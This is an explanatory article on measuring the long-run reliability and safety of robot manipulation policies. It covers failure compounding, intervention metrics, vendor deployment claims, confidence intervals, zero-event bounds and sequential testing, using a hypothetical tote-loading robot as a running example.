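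Small errors can build up even when every job succeeds. If each pick drags the pallet by one millimetre, the fortieth tote will be about four centimetres out of place. Motors heat up during an afternoon of lifting, and some controllers then reduce the current to protect them, which weakens the arm. Gripper pads also wear down. At 480 jobs a shift and 250 shifts a year, the tote robot makes 120,000 lifts a year, while LIBERO tests a policy 50 times on each task.

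*HolidayFactory 1.0* notes that simple retries often repeat the original mistake. After a missed grasp, the camera image is almost the same as before, so the policy may choose almost the same movement. If the tote robot misses 3% of first grasps and 3% of retries, both attempts fail in 0.09% of jobs. If retries instead fail 80% of the time because the cause of the first miss is still there, both attempts fail in 2.4% of jobs, only slightly below the 3% failure rate without retries.

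Benchmark episodes are too short for most of this to appear. According to the same paper, episodes last 2.5 to 12.5 seconds in ManiSkill3, 30 seconds in LIBERO, and 15 seconds to 6 minutes in RoboCasa365, a set of kitchen tasks. BEHAVIOR-1K, which simulates household chores, has some of the longest episodes, lasting 2.4 to 29 minutes. An early mistake in a 29-minute chore can spoil a later step, but an eight-hour shift is more than 16 times as long.

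### How failures compound

If each job succeeds with probability *p*, and jobs don't affect each other, the chance of *n* successes in a row is

$$P(\text{no failures in } n \text{ jobs})=p^n$$

A robot that succeeds in 95% of jobs completes 20 in a row only 36% of the time, and one that succeeds in 99% does so 82% of the time. For the tote robot, which does a job a minute, the formula gives:

| Success per job | Average time between failures | 20 jobs without a failure | 480-job shift without a failure |
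|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 minutes | 36% | practically never |
| 97% | 33 minutes | 54% | practically never |
| 99% | 100 minutes | 82% | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 17 hours | 98% | 62% |
| 99.978% | 76 hours | 99.6% | 90% |

A buyer who wants nine shifts in ten to pass without a failure therefore needs a robot that fails about 45 times less often than one with a 99% success rate.

Many buyers can accept a lower success rate, because a robot that notices a dropped tote and picks it up again doesn't need help. For unattended work, the important measure is the share of jobs in which the robot needs a person. With a 99% success rate, the tote robot would reach the same 90% target if it recovered from about 98% of its failures by itself.

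The formula assumes independent jobs, which is rarely true on a persistent scene. The exact expression is

$$P(\text{no failures in } n \text{ jobs})=\prod_{k=1}^{n}P(\text{job } k \text{ succeeds}\mid \text{all earlier jobs succeeded})$$

so only the robot's performance after an unbroken run of successes affects its chance of a clean shift. Whether the simple formula is too gloomy or too hopeful depends on how jobs affect each other and where the success rate came from.

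Suppose the tote robot succeeds in 99% of jobs that follow a success but only 50% of those that follow a failure, because a dropped tote gets in the way. It would then fail about nine times per shift instead of five, and its average success rate over many shifts would be 98.0%. Its chance of a clean shift would still be 0.8%, because a clean shift has no failures to affect later jobs. Putting the 98.0% average into the simple formula would give 0.007%, about a hundred times too low.

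Independence errs in the other direction when successful work gradually makes the job harder. Suppose the chance of failure rises steadily from 0.1% at the start of the shift to 1.9% at the end, as the motors heat up and the pallet moves. A tester who measured only freshly prepared scenes would find 99.9% success and predict a 62% chance of a clean shift. The true chance would be 0.8%. This is the more dangerous mistake for a buyer, because most published success rates come from freshly prepared scenes. (Dependence between jobs also affects how many runs a tester needs.)

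### Measuring a long run

Four measures describe most of what a buyer needs to know about productivity and help. Let *U* be the hours the robot spends operating, *D* the hours it spends waiting for or receiving help, *K* the number of interventions, and *N* the number of jobs completed successfully. Then

$$\text{throughput}=\frac{N}{U+D},\qquad \text{mean time between interventions}=\frac{U}{K}$$

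$$\text{mean recovery time}=\frac{D}{K},\qquad \text{availability}=\frac{U}{U+D}$$

Availability is the share of time that a robot can work. A robot that often needs help can still have high availability if each recovery takes only a few seconds, though the person helping it may get little other work done.

Some developers divide the whole length of the run by *K*, instead of only the operating time. This makes little difference when recovery is quick. But if a robot works for two hours, breaks down and spends the other six hours of the shift waiting for a part, the mean time between interventions is two hours by the formula above and eight hours by theirs.

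The results depend even more on what counts as an intervention. Suppose that in one shift a remote operator takes over the tote robot nine times, for one minute each. A worker also walks over four times to clear a dropped tote, which takes five minutes each time, and one emergency stop takes 11 minutes to resolve. The same shift can produce three sets of figures:

| What the seller counts | Interventions | Mean time between interventions | Mean recovery time | Availability |
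|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stops | 1 | 469 minutes | 11 minutes | 97.7% |
| Emergency stops and visits | 5 | 90 minutes | 6.2 minutes | 93.5% |
| All of these and remote help | 14 | 31 minutes | 2.9 minutes | 91.7% |

The strictest rule gives the shortest average recovery time because it counts many brief interventions. A seller could therefore quote the time between interventions under the loosest rule and the recovery time under the strictest, and both numbers would be correct. An intervention here means any outside help the robot needs before it can continue, so only the last row uses the full definition.

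None of the four measures includes harm. An emergency stop that prevents an injury counts the same as a visit to pick up a fallen tote, and a collision that doesn't interrupt work doesn't count at all. A target for the time between interventions can also make staff reluctant to press the stop button. Gao and colleagues warn that withholding necessary help can undermine safety. A buyer should record emergency stops and harmful contacts separately, and shouldn't reward the robot's supervisors for a low count.

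### An hour with Habilis-β

*Habilis-β* (2026), from the company Tommoro Robotics, compares policies on two of these measures. Its developers had found that policies trained on separate episodes could score well on single attempts but did much worse when they repeated a task. They therefore ran each policy continuously, usually for one hour, and reported tasks per hour and mean time between interventions.

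In the real-world test, a humanoid robot takes one object from each of two bins and drops both into a box moving past on a conveyor. The bins hold more than 100 objects in random piles, and every grasp changes the pile for the next one. An intervention is either a timeout, when the robot doesn't finish a cycle within the time limit, or an abort, when the operator ends the attempt, for example with an emergency stop. After either, someone resets the robot and its surroundings.

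The developers tested their own model and fine-tuned versions of π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. For some versions, they added "play" data, in which a person controls the robot to handle objects without a set task, and "cyclic" data, which are unbroken recordings of the same job being repeated.

| Policy | Training data | Tasks per hour | Time between interventions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Standard | 19 | 46.1 seconds | 19.6% |
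| π0.5 | Play and cyclic | 79 | 94.6 seconds | 67.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Standard | 33 | 53.7 seconds | 33.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Play and cyclic | 63 | 78.2 seconds | 57.7% |
| Habilis-β | Play and cyclic, with faster movements | 124 | 137.4 seconds | 82.7% |

The main reported result is that Habilis-β completed 6.5 times as many tasks as π0.5. Much of that gap comes from the training data, because π0.5 trained with play and cyclic data completed four times as many tasks as π0.5 trained without them. Habilis-β completed about 1.6 times as many tasks as the version with the added data. The comparison supports training on continuous work, but it can't separate the effect of the cyclic data from that of the play data.

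Even the best result is a long way from unattended work. At 137.4 seconds between interventions, the robot would need about 26 interventions an hour, or 210 in an eight-hour shift. Tommoro Robotics ran the test itself, and its operator decided when an attempt had timed out or needed to be aborted. Staff shuffled the objects in the bins after five interventions in a row, and refilled nearly empty bins if the robot had failed three times in a row. These rules are reasonable for comparing policies, but they remove some of the stuck states that a long run should expose. The three reported measures also leave out recovery time and contact force, so they don't show how available or safe the robot was.

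The simulated version has less carry-over between jobs. Its three tasks are emptying a bin, placing a pair of shoes and stacking three bowls. After each success the simulator supplies new objects in random positions, so the robot never has to deal with objects it placed badly. The simulated results still show two ways in which the time between interventions can mislead.

One drawback of measuring the time between interventions is that it penalises speed. When the developers trained Habilis-β to move faster through empty space, it completed 572.6 tasks an hour instead of 250.5, and its success rate rose slightly, from 76.8% to 78.5%. But the time between interventions fell from 72.4 to 39.2 seconds, because a faster robot makes more attempts per hour and so has more chances to fail. The faster version still completed slightly more tasks per intervention, about six instead of five. A manager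 who pays for each completed task would prefer it, but the person who clears the failures would be called nearly twice as often.

The other is that the time limit sets a minimum score. The limit is 15 seconds for two of the tasks and 30 seconds for the third, so a robot that never moved would average 20 seconds between interventions. GR00T N1.5 with standard data succeeded in 0.5% of attempts and scored 20.4 seconds. If the time limit had been ten minutes, a motionless robot would have scored 600 seconds, well above every policy's published result. The measure is therefore not comparable between tests with different time limits, and it can mislead when read without the throughput.

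### Seven factory tasks in simulation

24/7-Bench, the benchmark in *HolidayFactory 1.0*, goes further than the Habilis-β simulation, because the scene persists after successful jobs as well as failed ones. A simulated humanoid on wheels works in seven factory settings:

| Task | One job | What earlier jobs leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Conveyor loading | move a tote from a pallet to a belt | totes on the pallet and belt |
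| Flow-rack loading | move a container from a stack to a lane | filled lanes and a changed stack |
| Cart push | load a carton and push the cart to a dock | cart loads and occupied docks |
| Jig loading | put a part in a fixture, store it and fit an empty fixture | filled fixtures |
| Press tending | feed a part through a press | the state of the press and stamped parts |
| Valve operation | fill a beaker and move it to the output side | the valve position and filled beakers |
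| Barcode routing | put a parcel in the tote that matches its label | parcels already sorted |

Conveyor loading closely resembles the tote robot's work. Each job starts when a tote is ready on the pallet and ends when the tote enters an X-ray tunnel, after the robot has placed it upright on the belt. The tote later returns to the pallet, so the robot can load the same one several times.

The benchmark reports completed, failed, timed-out and unfinished jobs, along with throughput, time per job and motor energy used. If unfinished jobs weren't counted, a policy that finishes the easy totes and leaves the awkward ones would look fast. Some tasks also have conduct rules. In press tending, for instance, a hand inside the press while the ram is away from its home position is a violation.

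Like LIBERO, the benchmark can give the same score to a part dropped into a fixture as to one placed there carefully. Holiday Robotics suggests measuring impact, peak pressure and slipping, but notes that these measurements predict damage only when combined with limits for the particular material.

24/7-Bench has so far checked its scoring rules with scripted movements whose correct outcomes were known in advance. It has not compared any policies on its seven tasks or checked its simulator against a real robot. The benchmark is designed for runs lasting hours, but the paper's example evaluation of conveyor loading lasts only five minutes. 24/7-Bench is a good specification of a test, but it does not yet provide evidence about how long any policy can work.

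### Long runs by Physical Intelligence

Real robots have worked for much longer than an hour, but nearly all the published figures come from the companies that built the robots. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (July 2026) found that most results came from controlled laboratory conditions and that long-term reliability measures were absent.

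One of the best-known runs is by Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) report in *π∗0.6* that a two-armed robot running the company's newer model made espresso drinks for "13 hours straight" and did laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours "without interruptions". According to a company post, the coffee run went from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., a span of 18 hours. Both figures could describe the same day if the 13 hours exclude pauses.

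The paper doesn't say how many drinks, failures or interventions there were in the 13-hour run. In a separate espresso test, which allowed 200 seconds per drink and counted dropped equipment or spilled coffee as a failure, the model succeeded more than 90% of the time. If the robot worked steadily at that pace or faster, it attempted at least 234 drinks in 13 hours. Even at a 95% success rate, about 12 of those would have failed. "Straight" therefore probably means that the robot kept working, not that every drink succeeded.

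The claim is still informative because it suggests that the robot could return its tools and machine to a usable state many times, which an isolated attempt can't show. But it comes from the developer, and without a log nobody can calculate the time between interventions. Spilled coffee counted against the robot in the test, but there is no published record of contact force or near misses for the long run. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that training also depended on people to judge attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene.

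A later laundry project gives some idea of how much help a working robot needs. According to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), a robot at a commercial laundry ran autonomously 92% of the time, a figure that also comes from the company. The other 8% would be about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift. In a post by Physical Intelligence, a partner mentions remote specialists who intervene, and treats the number of interventions as something to reduce. The percentage doesn't show that number, because 38 minutes could be one long repair or 76 half-minute corrections. A remote specialist could look after many more robots in the first case than in the second.

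### Figure AI's 200-hour livestream

On 13 May 2026, Figure AI began livestreaming its humanoid robots turning packages barcode-side down on a conveyor. Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026) reports the company's claim that the robots worked for eight hours without human intervention. The company then continued the run, and Money.bg's *Роботи вършат човешка работа над седмица без спиране*, a Bulgarian news report, gives the final total as 249,560 packages in 200 hours, with no hardware failures.

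Three robots shared this work and swapped places when a battery ran low, after about four hours. They averaged one package every 2.9 seconds, about the speed of a single robot, so only one seems to have worked at a time. If so, each worked about 67 hours, with regular breaks in which its motors could cool. The run is evidence that three robots together could keep one workstation going for 200 hours, but not that any one of them could do it alone.

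Spare robots also change what counts as an intervention. According to Money.bg's *Хуманоидни роботи вече са на пълно работно време в склад*, Figure's chief executive said that a robot that detects a fault walks to a service area and requests a replacement. The workstation could then keep running without human help when individual robots break down. This is a legitimate way to improve availability. If each of three robots is available 90% of the time and they fail for unrelated reasons, at least one is available 99.9% of the time. But a spare doesn't help if the robots all run the same software and fail on the same unusual package.

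The broadcast showed mistakes that the headline total doesn't reflect. Yeniçağ's *Robotlar fabrikada 8 saat mesai yaptı*, a Turkish report, describes a box turned the wrong way, short pauses and missed packages. The robots carried on afterward, but that isn't always the right response, because a wrongly turned package would stop the tote robot's conveyor if the next machine couldn't read it. The reports don't give an error rate, but a rate of 1% would mean about 2,500 packages were handled wrongly.

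A livestream is better evidence than an edited video because the company can't choose its best hour afterwards. But it still isn't an independent measurement, since Figure AI ran the demonstration in a setting that Yeniçağ describes as resembling a logistics centre, and decided when to stop. The published figures don't include contact force or how close people came.

### Factory deployments

Several companies have also published results from working factories:

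| Deployment | Time | Work done | Claimed success | Failures this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 at BMW, South Carolina | 1,250 hours in 11 months | 90,000 parts | 99% | one every 83 minutes |
| Leju's Kuavo robots at ZhaoFeng, China | 1,000 hours in a year | 60,000 parts | above 98% | at most one every 50 minutes |
| Humanoid's HMND 01 at Siemens, Germany | more than 8 hours | 60 moves an hour | above 90% | at most one every 10 minutes |
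| AgiBot's robots in Nanchang, China | 64 hours in six days | 60,000 tasks | 99.99% | about one every 11 hours |

The last column assumes that the success rate applies to all the work. None of these results comes with an independent audit, a count of interventions or a record of contact force and near misses. A failed job may or may not have required help, so the last column doesn't measure the time between interventions.

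The BMW pilot is the longest by operating time. Tomorrow's World Today's *Why Humanoid Robots are Moving From Trade Shows to Assembly Lines* gives the 99% success rate. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a Czech report, says that the robot did only one operation, loading sheet-metal parts, in an area prepared and watched for that purpose. People nearby handled exceptions outside its job. The operating time averages about five hours per working day, which is real endurance. But Figure AI retired this model in September 2026 (*F.02 Decommission*, 2026), so the record doesn't transfer directly to the robot a customer would buy now.

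About a dozen robots load parts at ZhaoFeng, which makes wheel bearings. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that each load takes them 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. If the 1,000 hours is their combined total, they averaged less than 100 hours each in the year. *New Labor Clocks In* also says that the time between failures met the required standard, but gives neither the time nor the standard.

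AgiBot's claim is by far the strongest. Lebanon24's *روبوتات صينية تنفّذ عشرات آلاف المهام داخل مصنع* repeats the company's figures for robots that inspect products and handle materials, work that the company partly broadcast live. The robots reportedly succeeded at 99.99% of 60,000 tasks, which means about six failures. A tote robot with the same success rate would complete 95% of its shifts without a failure. The result depends on what AgiBot counted as a task and as a failure. If a robot dropped a part, picked it up again and finished, the company could reasonably have counted a success, but a buyer concerned about falling objects would want to know about the drop. The article also calls the 64 hours of work continuous, which can't be literally true because they were spread over six days.

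The Siemens trial is the closest match to the tote robot. Verdict's *Siemens trials Nvidia-powered humanoid robot for factory logistics* describes a robot that picks up, carries and sets down containers in an electronics factory at the same rate as the tote robot, 60 an hour. At exactly 90% success, 480 attempts would include 48 failures. If a worker needed two minutes to clear each one, that would take 96 minutes of their shift. If the robot recovered from nearly all of them by itself, it might need only one or two visits. The published figures are consistent with either case.

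AgiBot has since proposed a measure of useful work called Worken. PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* gives the formula as the number of active robots, times their autonomous working hours, times the ratio of their output to a benchmark for the task. Ten robots that each work autonomously for eight hours at 90% of the benchmark would score 72. Worken is a better measure than the number of robots sold, but the score is the same whether the hours come from one unbroken shift or hundreds of short stretches between interventions. It also doesn't subtract anything for harm.

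The tote robot's buyer can ask for a log that would settle most of these doubts. Each entry should give the time, the cause, the kind of help, how long the robot was out of action, and whether the arm or a tote touched anyone. The log should cover remote help, swapped robots and maintenance between shifts. It should also record each time a worker straightens a crooked tote in passing, since that counts as a reset.

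## How many trials and hours a claim needs

The buyer can count the tote robot's failures and harmful contacts from a log, but a low count in a short test may only mean the robot was lucky. A robot that hurts somebody once every 1,000 hours on average has a 96% chance of getting through a 40-hour trial without hurting anyone. A few hundred trials can support a claim about how often the robot succeeds, but a claim about rare injuries requires tens of thousands of hours.

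### Intervals for a success rate

A confidence interval is a range of true success rates that fit a test result reasonably well. If someone calculates 95% intervals for many separate tests, about 95% of those intervals will contain the true rate. The usual formulas assume that every trial has the same chance of success and that no trial affects another.

A robot that succeeds in 10 trials out of 10 has a measured success rate of 100%, but its 95% interval by the Wilson method runs from 72% to 100%. Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as MDP Designers*, give the formula for the two ends as

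$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the measured success rate, *n* is the number of trials, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. When every trial succeeds, the lower end simplifies to $n/(n+z^2)$, which for ten trials is 10/13.84, or 72%.

Gao and colleagues give an example in which the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval for 20 successes in 20 trials has a lower end of 83.2%. The lower end is the success rate at which a result at least this good would have a 2.5% chance of occurring. A robot with success rate *p* succeeds 20 times in a row with probability $p^{20}$, so the lower end solves $p^{20}=0.025$. For *k* successes in *n* trials, the lower end is the 2.5% point of a beta distribution with parameters *k* and *n* − *k* + 1, which a spreadsheet can calculate.

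| Result | Lower end, Wilson | Lower end, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 72.2% | 69.2% |
| 20 of 20 | 83.9% | 83.2% |
| 100 of 100 | 96.3% | 96.4% |

The methods differ because Wilson's approximates the probability of each number of successes with a bell curve, which fits poorly when a test has few trials or the success rate is close to 0 or 100%. Wilson intervals contain the true rate about 95% of the time on average, but less often for some true rates. Exact intervals contain it at least 95% of the time for every true rate. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) proves this for the one-sided version. The guarantee usually makes exact intervals a little wider. Either method is fine for comparing research results, but the exact one is better for a safety claim. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is a poor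 choice because it gives an interval of zero width after a perfect score.

Many robot tests are too small to support precise claims. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, reviewed 113 papers on robot hands, of which 89 reported tests on real robots. Nineteen of those 89 did not report how many trials they ran. Among the 39 that gave a number for each condition, the most common was 10 and the median was 15. *HAF-VLA* (2026) also used ten real trials per task, and it publishes its intervals. On one task, a method called ACT succeeded in three of the ten trials, which gives an interval of 11% to 60% for its success rate.

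According to Abuelsamen, measuring a success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 trials in the worst case, when the true rate is near 50%. Twenty trials per policy are too few to reliably distinguish two policies whose success rates differ by 20 points. Doing so takes about 57 matched pairs of trials, in which both policies start from the same scene, if the policies get different results in 30% of pairs.

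If the tote seller's 97% comes from 500 independent trials, the Wilson interval runs from 95.1% to 98.2%, so the buyer should expect about 9 to 23 failures in a 480-job shift. With only 100 trials, the interval runs from 91.5% to 99.0%, or about 5 to 41 failures.

### When a test ends without harm

Safety tests often end with no harmful events at all. If each of *n* independent trials has a probability *p* of a violation, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit on *p* is the value at which a clean test would be a 5% fluke:

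$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The same reasoning works for events that happen at a constant rate λ during *T* hours of operation:

$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}$$

The upper limit after a clean test is therefore about 3 divided by the exposure. This one-sided limit puts the whole 5% on the side that matters for safety. A two-sided interval, like the ones in the table, puts 2.5% on each side, so the 3 becomes 3.7.

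If the tote robot completes 500 test episodes without a harmful contact, the limit is 3/500, or 0.6% per job. At 60 jobs an hour, that is 0.36 harmful contacts an hour, which is 3,600 times the agreed bound of one per 10,000 hours. The robot may be far safer than that, but 500 one-minute jobs are only 8.3 hours of work, too little to show it.

To support the bound at 95% confidence, the robot needs about 30,000 hours without a harmful contact. Ten robots running day and night would take 125 days. A single robot working one shift a day, 250 days a year, would take 15 years.

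If a harmful contact does occur, the robot can still pass, but only after a longer test. The required exposure is *m* divided by the bound, where *m* solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\frac{e^{-m}m^i}{i!}=0.05$$

and *k* is the number of harmful contacts that the test plan permits.

| Harmful contacts permitted | Hours needed | Ten robots, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 125 days |
| 1 | 47,400 | 198 days |
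| 2 | 63,000 | 262 days |
| 3 | 77,500 | 323 days |

The shortest test is also the one a good robot is most likely to fail. A robot whose true rate of harmful contacts is half the bound has only a 22% chance of working 30,000 hours without one. At a tenth of the bound, the chance is 74%, and it rises to 92% under the plan that permits one contact in 47,400 hours. A seller who is confident in the robot may therefore prefer the longer test.

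Current deployments fall far short of these totals. Even if Figure AI's robot hurt nobody in its 1,250 hours at BMW, that record would support only the claim that it makes harmful contact at most once per 417 hours.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Stricter limits soon require more exposure than anyone could collect. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, is the classic argument that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of software on which lives depend. By the zero-event rule, demonstrating the aircraft figure of one failure per billion flight hours would take about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would need more than 340 years to accumulate those hours.

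Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around the problem. The first is to use reliability growth models, which predict the final failure rate from how the rate falls as programmers find and fix faults during development. They concluded that these models do not remove the need for excessive testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and choose each action by a vote among the versions. If the versions fail independently, multiplying their failure rates gives a very low combined rate, but no feasible experiment can show that they are independent enough.

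Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". He and Lorenzo Strigini developed this argument for safety-critical software, and Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock later applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. Any major change to the software would raise doubts about whether the earlier miles still counted.

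Whether direct testing is practical depends on the bound. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that where it is possible, a developer who only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The tote robot's bound is far looser than the aircraft figure, so 30,000 hours of testing is expensive but possible. A limit of one permanent injury per million hours would take three million hours, or 34 years for the same ten robots, so direct testing could not realistically support it.

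A test that measures harm to people has to put people at risk. Hours in an empty warehouse don't count, because nobody can be hit. If the tote robot only just met its bound, it would hurt three people on average during the 30,000 hours. That risk is a strong reason to gather other evidence first, even where the test is affordable.

### Using other evidence

Good prior evidence that a robot is safe can reduce the hours of testing needed. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, propose conservative Bayesian inference, with driverless cars as their example. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a full probability distribution for the failure rate before testing, and a distribution chosen for convenience can be unintentionally optimistic. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, and the method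 assumes the least favourable distribution that fits them.

A simple version works as follows. Before testing, the assessor is confident to degree θ that the rate of harmful contact is no higher than ε, which is well below the bound $\lambda_{\max}$. In the worst case, the rate is exactly ε if that belief is right and just above the bound if it is wrong. After *T* hours without harm, the assessor's confidence that the robot meets the bound is at least

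$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon T}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon T}+(1-\theta)e^{-\lambda_{\max}T}}$$

Suppose ε is one harmful contact per 100,000 hours, a tenth of the tote robot's bound. If the assessor starts 90% confident, 8,300 hours without harm raise that confidence to 95%. Starting at 50%, it takes 32,700 hours, slightly more than the zero-event rule requires, and starting at 95%, no testing is needed. Any reduction in testing therefore comes entirely from the earlier evidence, so the buyer should examine that evidence as carefully as the test. A record from an earlier model with the same arm and brakes might justify some confidence, but a new learned policy could easily make that record irrelevant.

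Design arguments split a rare event into more frequent ones that are easier to test. For the tote robot, these are dangerous movements by the policy (at most one per 100 hours) and failures of the independent protective stop to catch them (at most one in 100). A tester could support the first limit with about 370 hours without a dangerous movement and the second with about 370 successful stops in a row, which is far less testing than 30,000 hours. The number is 370 rather than 300 because each limit needs 97.5% confidence to give 95% confidence in both.

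The assumption of independence is the weak point, as it was for the programs that vote. Checking it directly would mean looking for dangerous movements that the stop missed, and if those occur once per 10,000 hours, the check takes as long as the original test. The tester can make independence more plausible by giving the stop its own sensors and power supply, and by injecting faults that might affect both systems. If the stop is simple enough, engineers can also check its whole design. These steps reduce the chance of a shared failure, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of that chance.

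Another option is to count less severe events that happen more often, such as light contacts or near misses. Suppose one contact in 50 is hard enough to count as harmful. The bound then corresponds to one contact of any kind per 200 hours, and 600 hours without contact would support it.

The result depends on the figure of one in 50, which has to be estimated from a record of many contacts and could change with a faster arm or a heavier tote. Some robots also have few minor accidents but occasional severe ones. Robot B, which crushed a hand in one job in 10,000 and otherwise caused no harm, would do very well in a test that counted bruises. A robot with many light contacts probably has a problem, but the absence of light contacts is much weaker evidence that severe harm is rare.

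### Stopping a test early

Testers naturally look at results as they arrive, but using those results to decide whether to extend a test can invalidate the statistics. Suppose a tester plans 30,000 hours with no harmful contacts, sees one, and extends the test to 47,400 hours, which would have been enough if the plan had allowed one contact from the start. A robot whose true contact rate is exactly at the bound now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. If the tester would also extend the test after a second contact, the probability rises to 9.4%.

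A sequential test avoids this by setting a rule for stopping that remains valid however often the tester looks. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed one for comparing a new policy with an old one. After each pair of trials, it updates an evidence score *X*, which starts at 1:

$$X_n=X_{n-1}\big[1+\xi_{n-1}(r_{1,n}-r_{0,n})\big]$$

Here $r_{1,n}$ and $r_{0,n}$ are the new and old policies' scores, from 0 to 1, in pair *n*. The weight $\xi_{n-1}$ is set using only earlier pairs. The tester declares the new policy better if *X* reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false claim. If α is 5%, the threshold is 20.

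The score *X* behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that the new policy is better. If it is not better, no bet favours the gambler, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, however long they play. With a constant weight of 0.5, *X* is multiplied by 1.5 for each pair in which only the new policy succeeds and halved for each pair in which only the old one succeeds. Eight wins without a loss bring *X* to 25.6, which is above 20, so the test can stop.

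Graded scores give the test more information than pass-or-fail scores. When both policies fail, pass-or-fail scores leave *X* unchanged, but graded scores multiply it by 1.25 if the new policy completed 90% of the task and the old one 40%. However, the test then compares average progress, and a policy that gets further on average may still finish fewer jobs.

Gao and colleagues report that a sequential test of pass-or-fail results reduces the number of trials needed by up to 32%. Snyder and colleagues tried graded scores on existing data from more than 4,500 trials on real robots and 2,000 in simulation. In the best cases, their method needed 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests and 50% fewer than sequential pass-or-fail tests. Abuelsamen reports that graded scores reduce the number of trials by about 45%, and cites a comparison that took 80 trials with pass-or-fail scores and 18 with graded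 ones.

Comparing several policies creates more chances for error. Eight policies form 28 pairs, and a tester who splits a 5% risk of error equally among them can allow only 0.18% for each. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by passing each settled pair's allowance to the undecided pairs and running more trials of policies that are hard to separate. The paper reports needing up to 50% fewer trials on real robots than other methods that also limit the risk of a wrong ranking. It also reports that ranking policies by evaluators' preferences, as RoboArena does, can produce high error rates with few comparisons.

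Like RoboArena's ranking, these comparisons depend only on differences between policies, so they can't establish an upper bound on either policy's risk. If the old policy makes a harmful contact every 100 hours and the new one every 1,000, a test that scores harm would soon favour the new policy, even though its rate of harmful contact is still ten times the tote robot's bound. If the test scores only progress on the task, the policy with the higher score could be the more harmful one.

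A tester can build a sequential test for the bound itself. One version compares the bound with a much lower rate $\lambda_1$:

$$X=e^{(\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_1)T}\left(\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_{\max}}\right)^{N}$$

where *N* is the number of harmful contacts in *T* hours, and the robot passes when *X* reaches 20. If $\lambda_1$ is a tenth of the tote robot's bound, the robot passes after 33,300 hours without harm, and each harmful contact adds 25,600 hours. The tester can look at the results every day without increasing the chance of passing a robot that exceeds the bound.

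No sequential testing rule can pass a robot in fewer than about 30,000 hours at 95% confidence. A robot whose rate of harm is exactly at the bound has more than a 5% chance of getting through any shorter period without harm, so a rule that passed robots sooner would be wrong too often. Sequential testing saves time mainly by ending the tests of bad robots early. A robot that hurts somebody every 100 hours on average would probably do so several times in the first few hundred hours, and the buyer could send it back.

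### Trials that depend on each other

All the formulas above count independent trials, and robot tests usually contain fewer of those than the total suggests. Suppose a tester runs 500 episodes, 50 on each of ten tasks. They may be close to independent for a claim about those ten tasks, provided the starting positions are a random sample of the ones that matter. For a claim about similar tasks in general, episodes on the same task partly repeat each other, because a policy that finds a task easy tends to succeed at it every time. The equivalent number of independent trials is

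$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where *n* is the total number of episodes, *m* is the number per task, and ρ is the correlation between results on the same task. With a correlation of 0.1, the 500 episodes are worth about 85 independent ones. If the policy always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others, the correlation is 1 and the 500 episodes are worth only ten.

Repeating a simulated benchmark such as LIBERO from its saved starting states can show how much the policy's own randomness affects the result, but it adds no new scenes.

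When a robot works without resets, each job is also affected by earlier ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models this dependence with two unknown probabilities: the chance that any one run of the software fails, and the chance that a run fails when the previous one did. An assessor using this method counts both the total failures and the failures that directly follow another failure.

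The earlier example in which the tote robot fails 1% of jobs after a success and 50% after a failure shows how much this matters. The correlation between neighbouring jobs is the difference between those two rates, 0.49. Over a long run, the equivalent number of independent jobs is

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

so the 480 jobs in a shift are worth about 164. An interval that treats them as 480 independent jobs would be about 40% too narrow.

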